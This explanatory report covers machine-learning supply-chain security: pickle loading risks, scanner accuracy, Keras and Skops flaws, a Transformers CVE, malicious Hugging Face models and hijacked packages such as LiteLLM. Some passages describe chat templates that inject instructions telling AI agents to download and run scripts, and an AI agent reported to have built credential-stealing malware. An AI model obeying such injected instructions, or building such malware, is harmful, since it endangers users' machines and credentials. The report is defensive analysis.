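PyTorch's list is the same for every library, so it is too short for some and longer than others need. PickleBall, a research tool by Kellas and colleagues, creates separate lists for each library. For flair, it starts from the class of object that a user expects to load and searches the library's source code for the classes of everything that object may contain, along with the functions that rebuild them. It keeps one list of what a pickle file may import and a much shorter one of what it may call. For flair,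 these lists have 1,186 and 62 entries.

PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle module while the model loads. If the file tries to import something that is not on the list, PickleBall inserts an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program later uses that placeholder. A model can therefore still load when its file contains a harmless leftover, such as a record of the training settings.

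Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Earlier studies had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the team built the other two to get past scanners. PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the benign models and blocked all the malicious ones. A benign model counted as loaded only if it also gave the same output as it did with ordinary pickle. The comparison included weights-only loading and two scanners. The scanners inspect and report on a model but don't restrict what it does in the user's program.

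| Tool | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Benign models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan, a scanner | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer, a scanner by Casey and colleagues | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loading | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

Most of PickleBall's failures involved YOLOv11, an image-recognition library whose files use inconsistent names for the same components. PickleBall failed to load 36 of the 51 YOLOv11 models, but it loaded 186 of the other 201, or about 93%. A customer who doesn't use YOLOv11 would probably have fewer problems than the overall figure suggests.

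PickleBall blocked every malicious model in the set, but all of them called functions that no harmless model needs, such as the one that runs system commands, so any sensible list of permitted functions would have blocked them. The test did not include an attacker who knows the list and tries to do harm by combining permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge this gap and knew of no such attack. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it. PickleBall restricts only what the pickle file does, so it gives no protection against a separate Python script or altered weights.

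### Scanners on the model hubs

Digregorio and colleagues compared five hubs: Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub. Only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploaded models. It runs the general antivirus program ClamAV and a tool called PickleScan, and adds results from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Each model's page shows the most severe of the four results.

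Scanners have the advantage of letting harmless models load, but they miss some malicious models and flag some harmless ones. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 recent models from Hugging Face and two other sites and identified 41 as malicious. When they ran four existing scanners on those 41, ModelScan missed 71%, PickleScan 44%, Fickling 20% and ModelAudit 7%. One of the 41, which opened a remote shell, had stayed on Hugging Face undetected for three days, and users had downloaded it 108 times.

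These rates may be too low, because Ali and Case could count only the malicious models that their own detector, ModelShield, had found, which leaves out any that escaped every tool. PickleBall's test set has a similar bias, since earlier scanning had already found 82 of its 84 malicious models.

A scanner with a low miss rate is also of little use if it flags nearly every file. Qin and colleagues collected 706 benign pickle models from popular repositories. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of them, about 25%, and Fickling flagged almost every model it could read. ModelScan raised few false alarms but could process only about 70% of the files. The set probably exaggerates the problem, because it consists of 685 files for which Hugging Face had no scan result and 21 it had labelled unsafe, although all 21 were benign according to Qin and colleagues.

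A false alarm takes a lot of work to resolve. Hugging Face's scanner marked some imports in a popular flair model as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to go through the model's operations and then read flair's source code to establish that the model was harmless. Few customers would do this for every download, so many will probably either give up a good model or learn to ignore the warning.

Newer scanners try to use more context. The one by Qin and colleagues follows a pickle file's instructions without executing the dangerous ones, and examines what the file does with each function it imports. ModelShield, by Ali and Case, loads and runs the model in a separate process and records its requests to the operating system, which takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model. Ali and Case report no false alarms on PickleBall's test set, but ModelShield can't catch code that stays inactive while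 it runs the model, for instance because the code waits for an input it isn't given. Both teams evaluated their own tools, and an attacker who studies the tools may evade them more often than the malicious models in either test did.

### Keras, Skops and the word "safe"

Digregorio and colleagues also examined five frameworks: TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. Most of the documented ways to save a model either offered no protection or gained it by leaving out part of the model. Two were presented as both complete and secure. Keras has a "safe mode", which is on by default and blocks untrusted Lambda layers. Skops, a Hugging Face library for saving scikit-learn models, shows the user any untrusted object types and loads them only after the user approves. Both describe the model in JSON and avoid pickle.

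The researchers read the source code of both and found six flaws. Each one let a model file run code of an attacker's choice during loading, and each received at least one CVE.

- Keras accepted a configuration file that named a function from outside Keras as if it were a layer. Version 3.9 limited the names to approved modules.
- A model could still misuse Keras's own internal functions, including one that switched safe mode off. JFrog independently reported part of this problem.
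- Keras ignored safe mode, without a warning, when it loaded a model in its older HDF5 format.
- In two places, Skops checked one name and then used another, so users could approve something harmless and get something else.
- When Skops created a model's documentation page, it silently fell back on pickle-based loading if the file was not in its own format.

The developers fixed all six flaws. Google's security team at first declined to act on the HDF5 flaw, saying that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. It told the researchers that "models are code". The Keras developers then fixed the flaw themselves in version 3.11.3. In JFrog's terms, Google treated the weakness as inherent, while the Keras developers treated it as an implementation mistake.

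The flaws show that a file can be unsafe even if its format holds only data, contrary to a common assumption. JSON can't run anything by itself, but Keras and Skops turn it into Python objects and function calls, so their security depends on how strictly they check each name. The more kinds of model a format can describe, the more they have to check.

Hugging Face's scanners did not reliably distinguish dangerous files from harmless ones. Several weeks after the flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their demonstration files with the company's permission. The two files that exploited the naming flaws in Skops were labelled "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the Skops format. Harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer that did nothing were labelled "Unsafe".

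The team then surveyed people who work with machine learning about how such labels affect them, and counted only the answers of the 53 respondents, out of 62, who had loaded or shared models. They saw short loading scripts and rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10. Switching on safe mode in the Keras script raised the average from 4.5 to 7.8 and reduced the number who worried about arbitrary code from 44 to 8. Weights-only mode in PyTorch had a smaller effect, raising the average from 5.9 to 7.0 and reducing the number worried from 28 to 13. A hub with built-in scanners would make 39 of the 53 more comfortable.

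Digregorio and colleagues consider this trust misplaced, and the Keras result supports them. Of the 44 participants whose main field was not cybersecurity, 40 had no concern about arbitrary code once safe mode was on. But it is reasonable to feel somewhat more comfortable with safe mode on, since it blocks the most direct attack and the alternative in the survey was no protection. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, so the exact shares may not apply to the whole profession.

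### CVE-2026-4372

Transformers had a similar problem with trust_remote_code, a setting that many companies rely on. Pluto Security found that a malicious configuration file could run code even when the user had left the setting at false. The user only had to load the model in the normal way, and would have seen no warning.

Three ordinary design decisions combined to cause this. When Transformers loaded a model's configuration, it copied nearly every field from the file into an internal object, including fields that only the library itself was meant to set. One of these determined which program the library used for attention, a central calculation in language models. Transformers could also download faster versions of that program from Hugging Face, and it did so whenever the field's value had the form of a repository name. An attacker could therefore enter the name of their own repository,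 and the library would download and run the Python code in it. The check on trust_remote_code covered the Python files that come with a model, but not code downloaded this way. Saving the weights as Safetensors would not have prevented the attack, because it did not involve the weights.

The sources differ on which versions of Transformers have the flaw. The official CVE record, huntr's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists all versions before 5.3.0. According to Pluto Security, the flaw affects only versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on computers that also have the optional kernels package. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) repeats Pluto Security's version range.

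Pluto Security is probably right, since it identifies the change that introduced the flaw in version 4.56.0, while the record doesn't specify the first affected version. A vulnerability scanner that relies on the record will also warn about older versions that never had the flaw. Both sources recommend version 5.3.0 or later.

They also differ on severity. Pluto Security proposed a score of 9.6 (critical), but Hugging Face reduced it to 7.8 (high), and the record uses the lower score. An assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added on 26 May 2026 lists no known exploitation.

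The number of exposed computers is hard to estimate. People and automated systems downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times in the six months before the fix, but many of those downloads were repeats, and most of the computers probably lacked the kernels package. The download count for kernels in the same period, about 1.7 million, is the better guide, though it leaves out ready-made container images that included the package. Pluto Security argues that the need for kernels concentrated the risk on valuable targets, because companies that run models on graphics processors are the most likely to install it.

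Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, nine days after Pluto Security's first report. Transformers now ignores the field that Pluto Security used and one similar field when they appear in a configuration file. It also requires trust_remote_code before it loads such programs from outside an official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones protects only against dangers developers have already thought of.

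The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one line among routine corrections, without a CVE number or a severity. The CVE record did not appear until 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Until then, a firm that had pinned an affected version could learn that it needed to upgrade only from that line. Vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads around the time the record appeared.

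## How common are malicious models, and who uses unsafe ones?

Published figures for dangerous models on Hugging Face range from five to tens of thousands, mainly because sources count different things. Some count every model in a format that could carry code. Others count only models that a scanner has flagged, and the smallest figures include only models in which someone has found an actual attack.

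### Formats, flags and attacks

Unsafe formats such as pickle are common, although most pickle files contain no attack. Qin and colleagues found pickle in 9.3% of popular repositories. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites a similar finding by Siddiq and colleagues, who studied remote code execution across several model hubs.

Most published counts of flagged models come from Protect AI, one of the companies that scan Hugging Face. The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. The four million figure is probably wrong, since Nguyen and colleagues give it as the number of scans, which covered 1.4 million repositories. If so, nearly 4% of the repositories had an issue, rather than just over 1%. The 352,000 figure counts issues rather than models,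 and each affected model had about seven on average.

Confirmed attacks are much rarer, and it isn't always clear what their makers intended. In early 2024, JFrog found roughly 100 models that performed hidden actions when loaded. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024) reports that most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. A year later, the security company ReversingLabs found two models that opened a remote shell. They had apparently stayed online for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). The ReversingLabs researcher thought they looked like a test of a new method. JFrog's researchers were more concerned about such models, because a harmless demonstration doesn't need to give a stranger control of the user's machine.

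Researchers have tried to automate the work of confirming whether a model in a suspicious format contains an attack. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao et al., 2024) presents MalHug, a detector that traces whether data in a model can reach a dangerous function. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such a tool finds only the patterns its developers specified in advance.

### Flagged models in public code

A flagged model can do harm only if someone loads it, so Nguyen and colleagues looked for people who used the 16,977 models that Protect AI's database listed in January 2026. They searched GitHub, the largest site for public source code, for the models' exact names. They also checked Hugging Face's records for models fine-tuned from a flagged one and for Spaces, web applications hosted by Hugging Face, that used one.

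| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 code repositories |
| Code repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuning on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

These numbers show where a dangerous model could do harm, but not that anyone ran one. The model with the most mentions, 976 in 350 code repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing, and it appears mainly in automated tests. But the search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running, so Nguyen and colleagues consider their totals a lower limit.

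Users of unsafe models include established projects such as Spark NLP, a text-processing library, and Activepieces, an automation platform. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers use these models because they value convenience or don't know about the warnings, but the researchers did not ask any developers.

### A flagged sentiment classifier

The flagged model with the most mentions outside testing classifies the sentiment of text in several languages. The kitchenware firm could easily have chosen it instead of training its own classifier. The model has more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appears 594 times in 449 code repositories. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run arbitrary code when loaded.

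The flag shows that something in the file matched a scanner's rules. It doesn't show that the code is harmful, that the publisher meant harm or that any user was harmed. Nguyen and colleagues in one place describe the flagged files as confirmed malicious, but they also warn that automatic labels may be unreliable and that their counts don't imply exploitation. The warnings fit their evidence better. False alarms were also common in tests by Qin and colleagues. The flagged model with the most derivatives (100) is YOLO11, which was published by its actual developer, Ultralytics, not an impostor.

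A false alarm is therefore a likely explanation for the sentiment classifier too. An attack that reached so many users would probably have led to complaints by now, although a program that quietly copies passwords can go unnoticed for a long time.

If the flag were correct, many people would be exposed. The model appears in 82 Spaces, and five code repositories publish container images that include it. Other people have fine-tuned it into 24 more models, which have 11,925 downloads in total. Only four of the 24 use Safetensors.

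Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the danger may have passed to some of these derivatives, several of which triggered warnings about pickle imports. This is possible but far from certain. Hidden instructions would run on the computer of whoever fine-tunes the model, but the training program then writes a new file and would not normally copy the instructions into it. A derivative more reliably inherits the weights, including any hidden behaviour in them, which these scans don't measure.

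### How developers load flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues next examined 1,156 Python files from 817 code repositories, leaving out tests. They converted each file into a graph that shows how the model's name moves through the program, and searched the graphs for recurring patterns. In the simplest pattern, the program passes the name straight to a loading function. Other programs store the name in a variable first or pass it to a function the developer wrote.

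Some programs load the model only if a condition holds, and that condition could include a security check. In the recurring patterns, however, the conditions concerned only practical matters, such as which model to load or whether the computer already had a copy. None involved comparing the file with a known fingerprint or checking its *provenance*, a verifiable record of who made a file, from what and by which process.

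This is good evidence that such checks are rare, but it can't show that nobody makes them. The search kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each framework, so a check that only one developer wrote would not appear.

The researchers also checked whether the programs used the protections that the frameworks offer. They found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model by a relevant route, and judged that 553 met the conditions for the reported danger. In 272 of these, the program used a loading function that they judged to have no safeguard against hidden code. They separately counted 48 places where the developer had explicitly allowed code from the model's repository to run.

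The figure of 553 probably overstates the danger. It includes programs that call PyTorch's loading function without specifying weights-only mode, and programs that load a Keras model without specifying safe mode. Both protections are now on by default, so a developer who omits the setting is still protected if they use a recent version. A developer who has pinned an old version of PyTorch may not be. The count doesn't separate these two groups, so it can't show how many of the programs an attacker could exploit.

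### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

The lowest count comes from the largest scan. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reported for the security site Malspark that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. That is about one repository in 655,000, compared with about one in 3,500 in Ali and Case's sample.

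All five of Malspark's cases were GGUF language models from two accounts. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) describes how they worked. The first account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected to appear soon. The other two held "uncensored" models with a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and give the attacker remote control.

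At first, nothing started the program hidden in the model files. On 26 November the attacker changed the models' chat templates so that every answer began with a command. A user who pasted the command into Windows would extract and run the program.

The second account's three models targeted AI agents, which are programs that let a language model carry out tasks with tools. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false instruction for the agent to download and run a script. This could work only if the model had access to a command line.

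Loading any of the five files was therefore harmless by itself, so the number of downloads, 2,428, is not the number of victims, despite Düzgün's title. People who downloaded the first account's models before 26 November received the hidden program without the template that would have prompted them to run it. Some people may also have downloaded a file more than once. Nobody has published a count of people who ran the malware.

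Other outlets have checked parts of the report. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. Ollama, another source of models, still offered an identical copy of one file, with 173 downloads shown on its page. KIberblick compared the file's digital fingerprint with the published one but didn't repeat the analysis. In the Hong Kong site HK01, 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* puts the downloads from Hugging Face at 2,807 by the time of removal.

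Malspark's method explains much of the gap between its result and Ali and Case's. Malspark scanned 572,184 chat templates without running them, and its published scanner also checks for data after the weights in GGUF files. Neither check would find a malicious pickle file, a Python script that steals passwords or a backdoor in the weights. Ali and Case's tool monitors each model as it runs, and they sampled recent models, some from other sites. The Malspark result is a useful count of two kinds of attack, but it can't be used to estimate the total number of malicious models on the hub.

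A scan also covers only what is online when it runs. Two attacks widely reported in 2026 disappeared within about a day, so a later scan of the hub would have missed both.

### The fake OpenAI privacy filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The kitchenware firm might use such a model to remove customers' names from reviews before training. By 7 May, a copy from an account called Open-OSS was the top trending repository on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy's description was almost identical to OpenAI's, except that it told users to download the repository and run a script.

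The script first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loading program. It then fetched a command from a public website for sharing text, which let the attackers change the malware without touching the repository. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. On Linux and macOS, it failed without an error message.

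Cloud training jobs usually run on Linux, so this malware would probably have failed there. The greater danger to a cloud customer was that a developer would run it on a Windows laptop that held keys to the company's account. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to replace their cloud access tokens and passwords.

In under 18 hours, the repository gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considered both numbers almost certainly inflated. The evidence is stronger for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two auto-generated patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer didn't break down the downloads this way, but attackers who had faked the likes had the same reason to fake downloads.

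Even so, some reports treated the downloads as infections. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, wrote that the malware had gone to more than 240,000 computers. Downloading the repository did not run the script, and the script worked only on Windows, so fewer computers must have been infected even if every download had been real.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account that contained nearly the same script. They had been online since 24 April, about two weeks before HiddenLayer noticed the fake filter. They may have lasted longer because none of them had reached the top of the rankings by imitation.

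### Credential-stealing models from an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, a new account on Hugging Face published a repository that it described as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2, but that held malicious code instead of a working model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog attributed the repository with high confidence to ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems. Whoever directed the agent remains unidentified.

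The configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, which ran if the user had enabled trust_remote_code. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the attacker also tried to run code through the chat template. PyTorch's weights-only mode would have blocked the code in the pickle files, and the restricted template environment in Transformers would have blocked the attempt through the chat template. Once running, the code collected passwords and access keys from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that allows its servers to use the hub might not notice such an upload among its normal traffic.

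The agent's own machine was the first to run the code. Fourteen seconds after publishing the model, the agent tested it and uploaded its own access key, database password and list of tasks. JFrog's attribution relies on this leaked material, which is unusually direct evidence for such a case.

Five hours later, the account, under another name, uploaded a second model. It contained no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Its code searched for storage folders and database settings that suggest a particular model-serving platform, so this attack was probably aimed at a hosted service. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

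The case also shows how much a count of malicious models depends on the definition of one. Only two of the 13 repositories contained a model built to steal credentials. Nine held malformed files that the agent used to test a loading program, and the names of the other two suggest that they were for storing stolen data.

### Is the threat overstated?

The low counts support part of the sceptics' case. Most flagged models probably contain no attack, and nobody has shown that the best-known malicious ones infected large numbers of people. Reports that treat 352,000 scanner findings or 244,000 downloads as a measure of harm exaggerate the harm. A company that gets a model from its original developer and checks the name carefully is unlikely to encounter any of the attacks described here.

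The share of malicious repositories is a poor guide to a user's risk, because people don't choose repositories at random. More than three-quarters of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied did not appear in any public code that they could find. Attackers try to attract users by copying famous names and buying or faking popularity. The fake privacy filter was one of millions of repositories, but for a short time it was the one Hugging Face's visitors were most likely to see.

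The counts are also low partly because scanners miss some malicious models. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the five GGUF models while they were online, and the two models from ReversingLabs's report had gone undetected for months. The counts also leave out backdoors in the weights, which none of the scans checked for.

Some abuse of Hugging Face involves no model file. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog found 3,501 Spaces and 201 model repositories that attackers had used in late November 2026 to lead people to malware on other sites. Some of the model repositories were empty, so a scanner would have had nothing to examine. The attackers targeted people looking for game cheats, and few machine-learning developers would have followed those links. Counting these pages as "malicious models" would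 greatly overstate the danger Hugging Face posed to companies.

The possible damage also differs between users. The November malware might have found little of value on a hobbyist's computer, while a company's model server can hold the keys to its databases and its customers' data. One successful attack on such a server could do more harm than thousands of downloads that nobody ran. Estimating that risk would require knowing how often companies load unfamiliar models on these servers, which a search of public code can't reveal.

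## How does a hijacked package or model name spread?

An attacker who takes over an existing package or model name can reach everyone who already uses it, whereas the fake privacy filter reached only people who picked the wrong repository. For example, anyone who gains control of one of the 29 package names in the kitchenware firm's notebook can run code on the firm's machine.

Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can register an unused name. To publish a new version, a developer's program sends PyPI a token that works like a password. PyPI can check that the token is valid, but not who is using it. Hugging Face identifies a model by an account name and a model name, and serves whatever the account's current holder has uploaded.

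Downloads often happen with nobody watching. Many projects have a build pipeline, a set of programs that automatically tests, packages and publishes each change to the code. The pipeline downloads its own tools by name and often holds the tokens for publishing, so an attacker who hijacks one tool can gain control of more names.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) contrasts hijacked packages with the usual malware on the index. Most malware arrives as a new package, often with a misleading name, and its makers depend on somebody installing it. A hijacked package already has users, and many of their machines will download the next version automatically.

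### torchtriton

PyTorch's developers publish a "nightly" version for people who want to test unfinished features. In late 2022, the nightly version for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own index. Their install command made pip, Python's standard installer, search both that index and the public index PyPI. A stranger registered the unclaimed name on PyPI, and pip installed the stranger's package instead of the real one. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. Any company that uses a private index alongside PyPI can have the same problem with its internal packages.

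On 31 December 2022, PyTorch's developers warned everyone who had installed the Linux nightly version through pip between 25 and 30 December. The fake package contained a program that collected environment variables (settings that often include passwords), keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. The program sent this data out disguised as look-ups of internet addresses, which many firewalls let through.

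The program ran only when someone's code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so installing it did not always lead to theft. The notice showed what the program could send, but not how many people lost data. Someone claiming to own the package said it was security research and that they had deleted the files, but outsiders could not verify these claims. PyTorch's stable releases did not use torchtriton. The developers switched the nightly version to a package named pytorch-triton and registered that name on PyPI themselves.

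### Ultralytics

In December 2024, attackers used the build pipeline of Ultralytics, the developer of YOLO, to publish malicious code. The pipeline ran on GitHub Actions. One of its workflows, or lists of automatic steps, started whenever an outsider proposed a change, and ran with the project's own permissions. It copied the name of the outsider's branch (their separate line of changes) into a command. An attacker put their own command in a branch name, and the workflow executed it. The attacker then tampered with stored files that the pipeline reused when it built a release.

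PyPI's analysis at the time found that two releases, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, came out of the project's normal release process with a cryptocurrency miner inside. The miner was not in the source code on GitHub, so reading that code would not have revealed the attack. A few days later, the attackers published two more malicious releases using an old PyPI token that the project no longer needed but had not revoked.

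The attackers therefore altered four releases and used one stolen token. Users' machines spent processor time on mining, which costs money on a rented cloud computer. The attackers could have used the same access to distribute a program that steals passwords. In its 2026 report, PyPI still warns developers about both parts of the method: the GitHub trigger pull_request_target, which starts such workflows, and the use of branch names in commands.

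### Trivy and LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many language-model providers through one interface. Companies also run it as a proxy, a shared server that forwards all their requests. Either way, it usually has access to keys for several providers, so an attacker who compromises LiteLLM may not need to break into any of the providers.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, Aqua Security's program for scanning software for known flaws. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace the original break-in to a workflow with the pull_request_target trigger. Aqua disclosed a compromise on 1 March 2026 and replaced its credentials over several days. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes the company admitting that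 it had not cancelled all the old credentials at the same time. The attackers could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials as Aqua created them.

On 19 March, attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, they also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's add-on for GitHub Actions. A tag is a label that someone with enough access can move to different code, so even a project that asked for an older version by its tag could receive the malicious one. Researchers attribute the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group that became prominent in late 2025.

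LiteLLM's build pipeline used Trivy as a security scanner. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes three weaknesses that together let the attackers in. The pipeline didn't specify a version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained permanent tokens for publishing LiteLLM. The compromised scanner could therefore read tokens it didn't need. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, present this account as provisional, but PyPI's report also names Trivy as the source of the exposed token.

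On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. As with Ultralytics, the source code on GitHub stayed clean.

In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the proxy file and ran when a program imported that file. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* explains that 1.82.8 also installed a startup file, which Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM. On a machine-learning server, where most programs are in Python, the malicious code could run within seconds of installation.

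The code searched for cloud keys (for AWS, Google and Microsoft), database passwords, login keys, cryptocurrency wallets, and tokens for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an internet address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also tried to spread to every machine in a Kubernetes cluster and could install a backdoor that regularly checked for more software to download.

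#### Time online

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes, and several later reports repeated this figure or said "within the hour". PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours.

PyPI's figure is the most credible, partly because PyPI did the blocking. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. That would be about 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, but PyPI puts the usual rate for all LiteLLM versions at about 1,700. Over two and a half hours, the average is just under 800 a minute, a little less than half the usual rate. This is consistent with PyPI's conclusion that 40–50% of installs did not specify a version and took the newest.

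The difference matters because a company that checked only the first 40 minutes of its logs could have missed most of the dangerous period. LiteLLM was more cautious in its instructions than in its estimate, telling users to check everything they had installed up to 16:00 UTC.

#### Indirect recipients

Many people who received the malicious versions had probably never chosen to install LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's notice, other packages could have brought it in as a transitive dependency, including frameworks for building AI agents and tools that connect language models to other software. Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch, who first raised the alarm, got it through a plugin for his code editor. The malware used up his computer's memory, and might have stayed hidden for longer if it had been better written.

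Any container image that a company built during those hours without pinning LiteLLM's version could also still contain the malware after it was removed from PyPI.

LiteLLM's official container images were unaffected because the developers had fixed the versions of the packages in them and did not download LiteLLM from PyPI to build them. The company's hosted service was also unaffected. This was partly luck, since the attackers could probably have replaced the images too. Dholakia and Jaff list the tokens for publishing container images among those in the shared environment.

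Avoiding a package altogether gives stronger protection. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the Python package from Mistral, a French AI company, as part of a campaign against more than 170 packages. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models, but LiteLLM (2026) reported that its users were safe because its developers had written their own code for contacting Mistral and never installed the package.

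#### Stolen data

Better evidence of theft than the download count came in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data from the March attack. It linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another company, CloudSEK, counted nearly 2,500 exposed organisations, and SOCRadar mentions roughly 434,000 files from build pipelines.

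The archive confirms that the attackers obtained data on a large scale, but it doesn't prove that 2,488 companies lost working passwords. A company's domain can appear in a supplier's or customer's file. Some companies had presumably replaced their keys by then, though others may not have known they needed to. The names of the affected companies became public only in August, five months after the attack (G DATA, 2026).

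None of these sources reports that the attackers used the March credentials to alter a model or training dataset. The attackers could have done so wherever a stolen key gave write access to a company's cloud storage.

According to PyPI, such attacks can sustain themselves because malware on a developer's machine collects publishing tokens, which the attackers use to hijack other packages that then collect more tokens. In the same campaign, attackers also hijacked Telnyx, a package for a communications service, and PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to block it. Security tools are useful targets because developers give them access to stored secrets.

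### The second LiteLLM compromise

On 21 October 2026, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, and unlike in March, the malware also reached the official container images. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC and the infected image was available from 11:46 to 14:20. Anyone who downloaded the official image under the tag "latest", "main-latest" or "main-stable" in that period received the malware. Customers of the company's private registry were unaffected.

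LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week by then. If the share of installs that took the newest version was the same as in March, the malicious package would have had roughly 95,000 to 120,000 downloads. This is an extrapolation, and it could be too high if many users started pinning LiteLLM to a specific version after March.

The developers had substantially changed their release process since the first attack. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists several of the changes and explains how the attackers got around each, based on the company's first account. LiteLLM later warned that parts of that account were wrong or incomplete, so some details in the table may need correction.

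| Safeguard in place | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| Short-lived publishing tokens instead of permanent ones | The attackers started the real release process, which was allowed to publish |
| Signed packages and images | The release process signed the malicious version |
| Protection against unreviewed changes to the code | An owner's stolen login allowed the attackers to switch it off |
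| Approval before a release | The attackers approved it from a second engineer's account |
| Publishing only from an account bound to one office laptop | The team had temporarily given more people release rights that week |

The attackers had stolen GitHub logins from three engineers. They used the first to change the release workflow so that it fetched LiteLLM's code from "Berri-AI/litellm", which differs from the genuine "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen. They used the third to delete the workflow's records, which slowed the investigation.

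LiteLLM confirmed in later posts that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version in October. That version would have passed a signature check, because a signature proves only which process produced a file. A check could have exposed the malicious packages in March, because the attackers had uploaded those without using the pipeline.

The changes blocked the route used in March, because a compromised scanner could no longer read a permanent PyPI token and use it later from another computer. The October attackers needed several accounts and had to change the release process, which is much more work. But an owner's login could override the new controls, and the team kept such logins on ordinary work computers.

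It is less certain how the attackers got the three logins. In its first account, LiteLLM said that the coding assistant Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in text that passes through the proxy. The company logged this text on an internal server that outsiders could reach from the internet, and it suspected that the attackers had entered through a recently patched flaw. In a separate incident in March, LiteLLM had found that its logs could contain users' access keys in plain text.

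The October malware searched for much the same things as the earlier version, plus saved browser passwords and login files for AI coding assistants. It also tried to copy provider keys from the databases of LiteLLM proxies, though researchers at the security company Socket cautioned that this did not show the attackers had succeeded.

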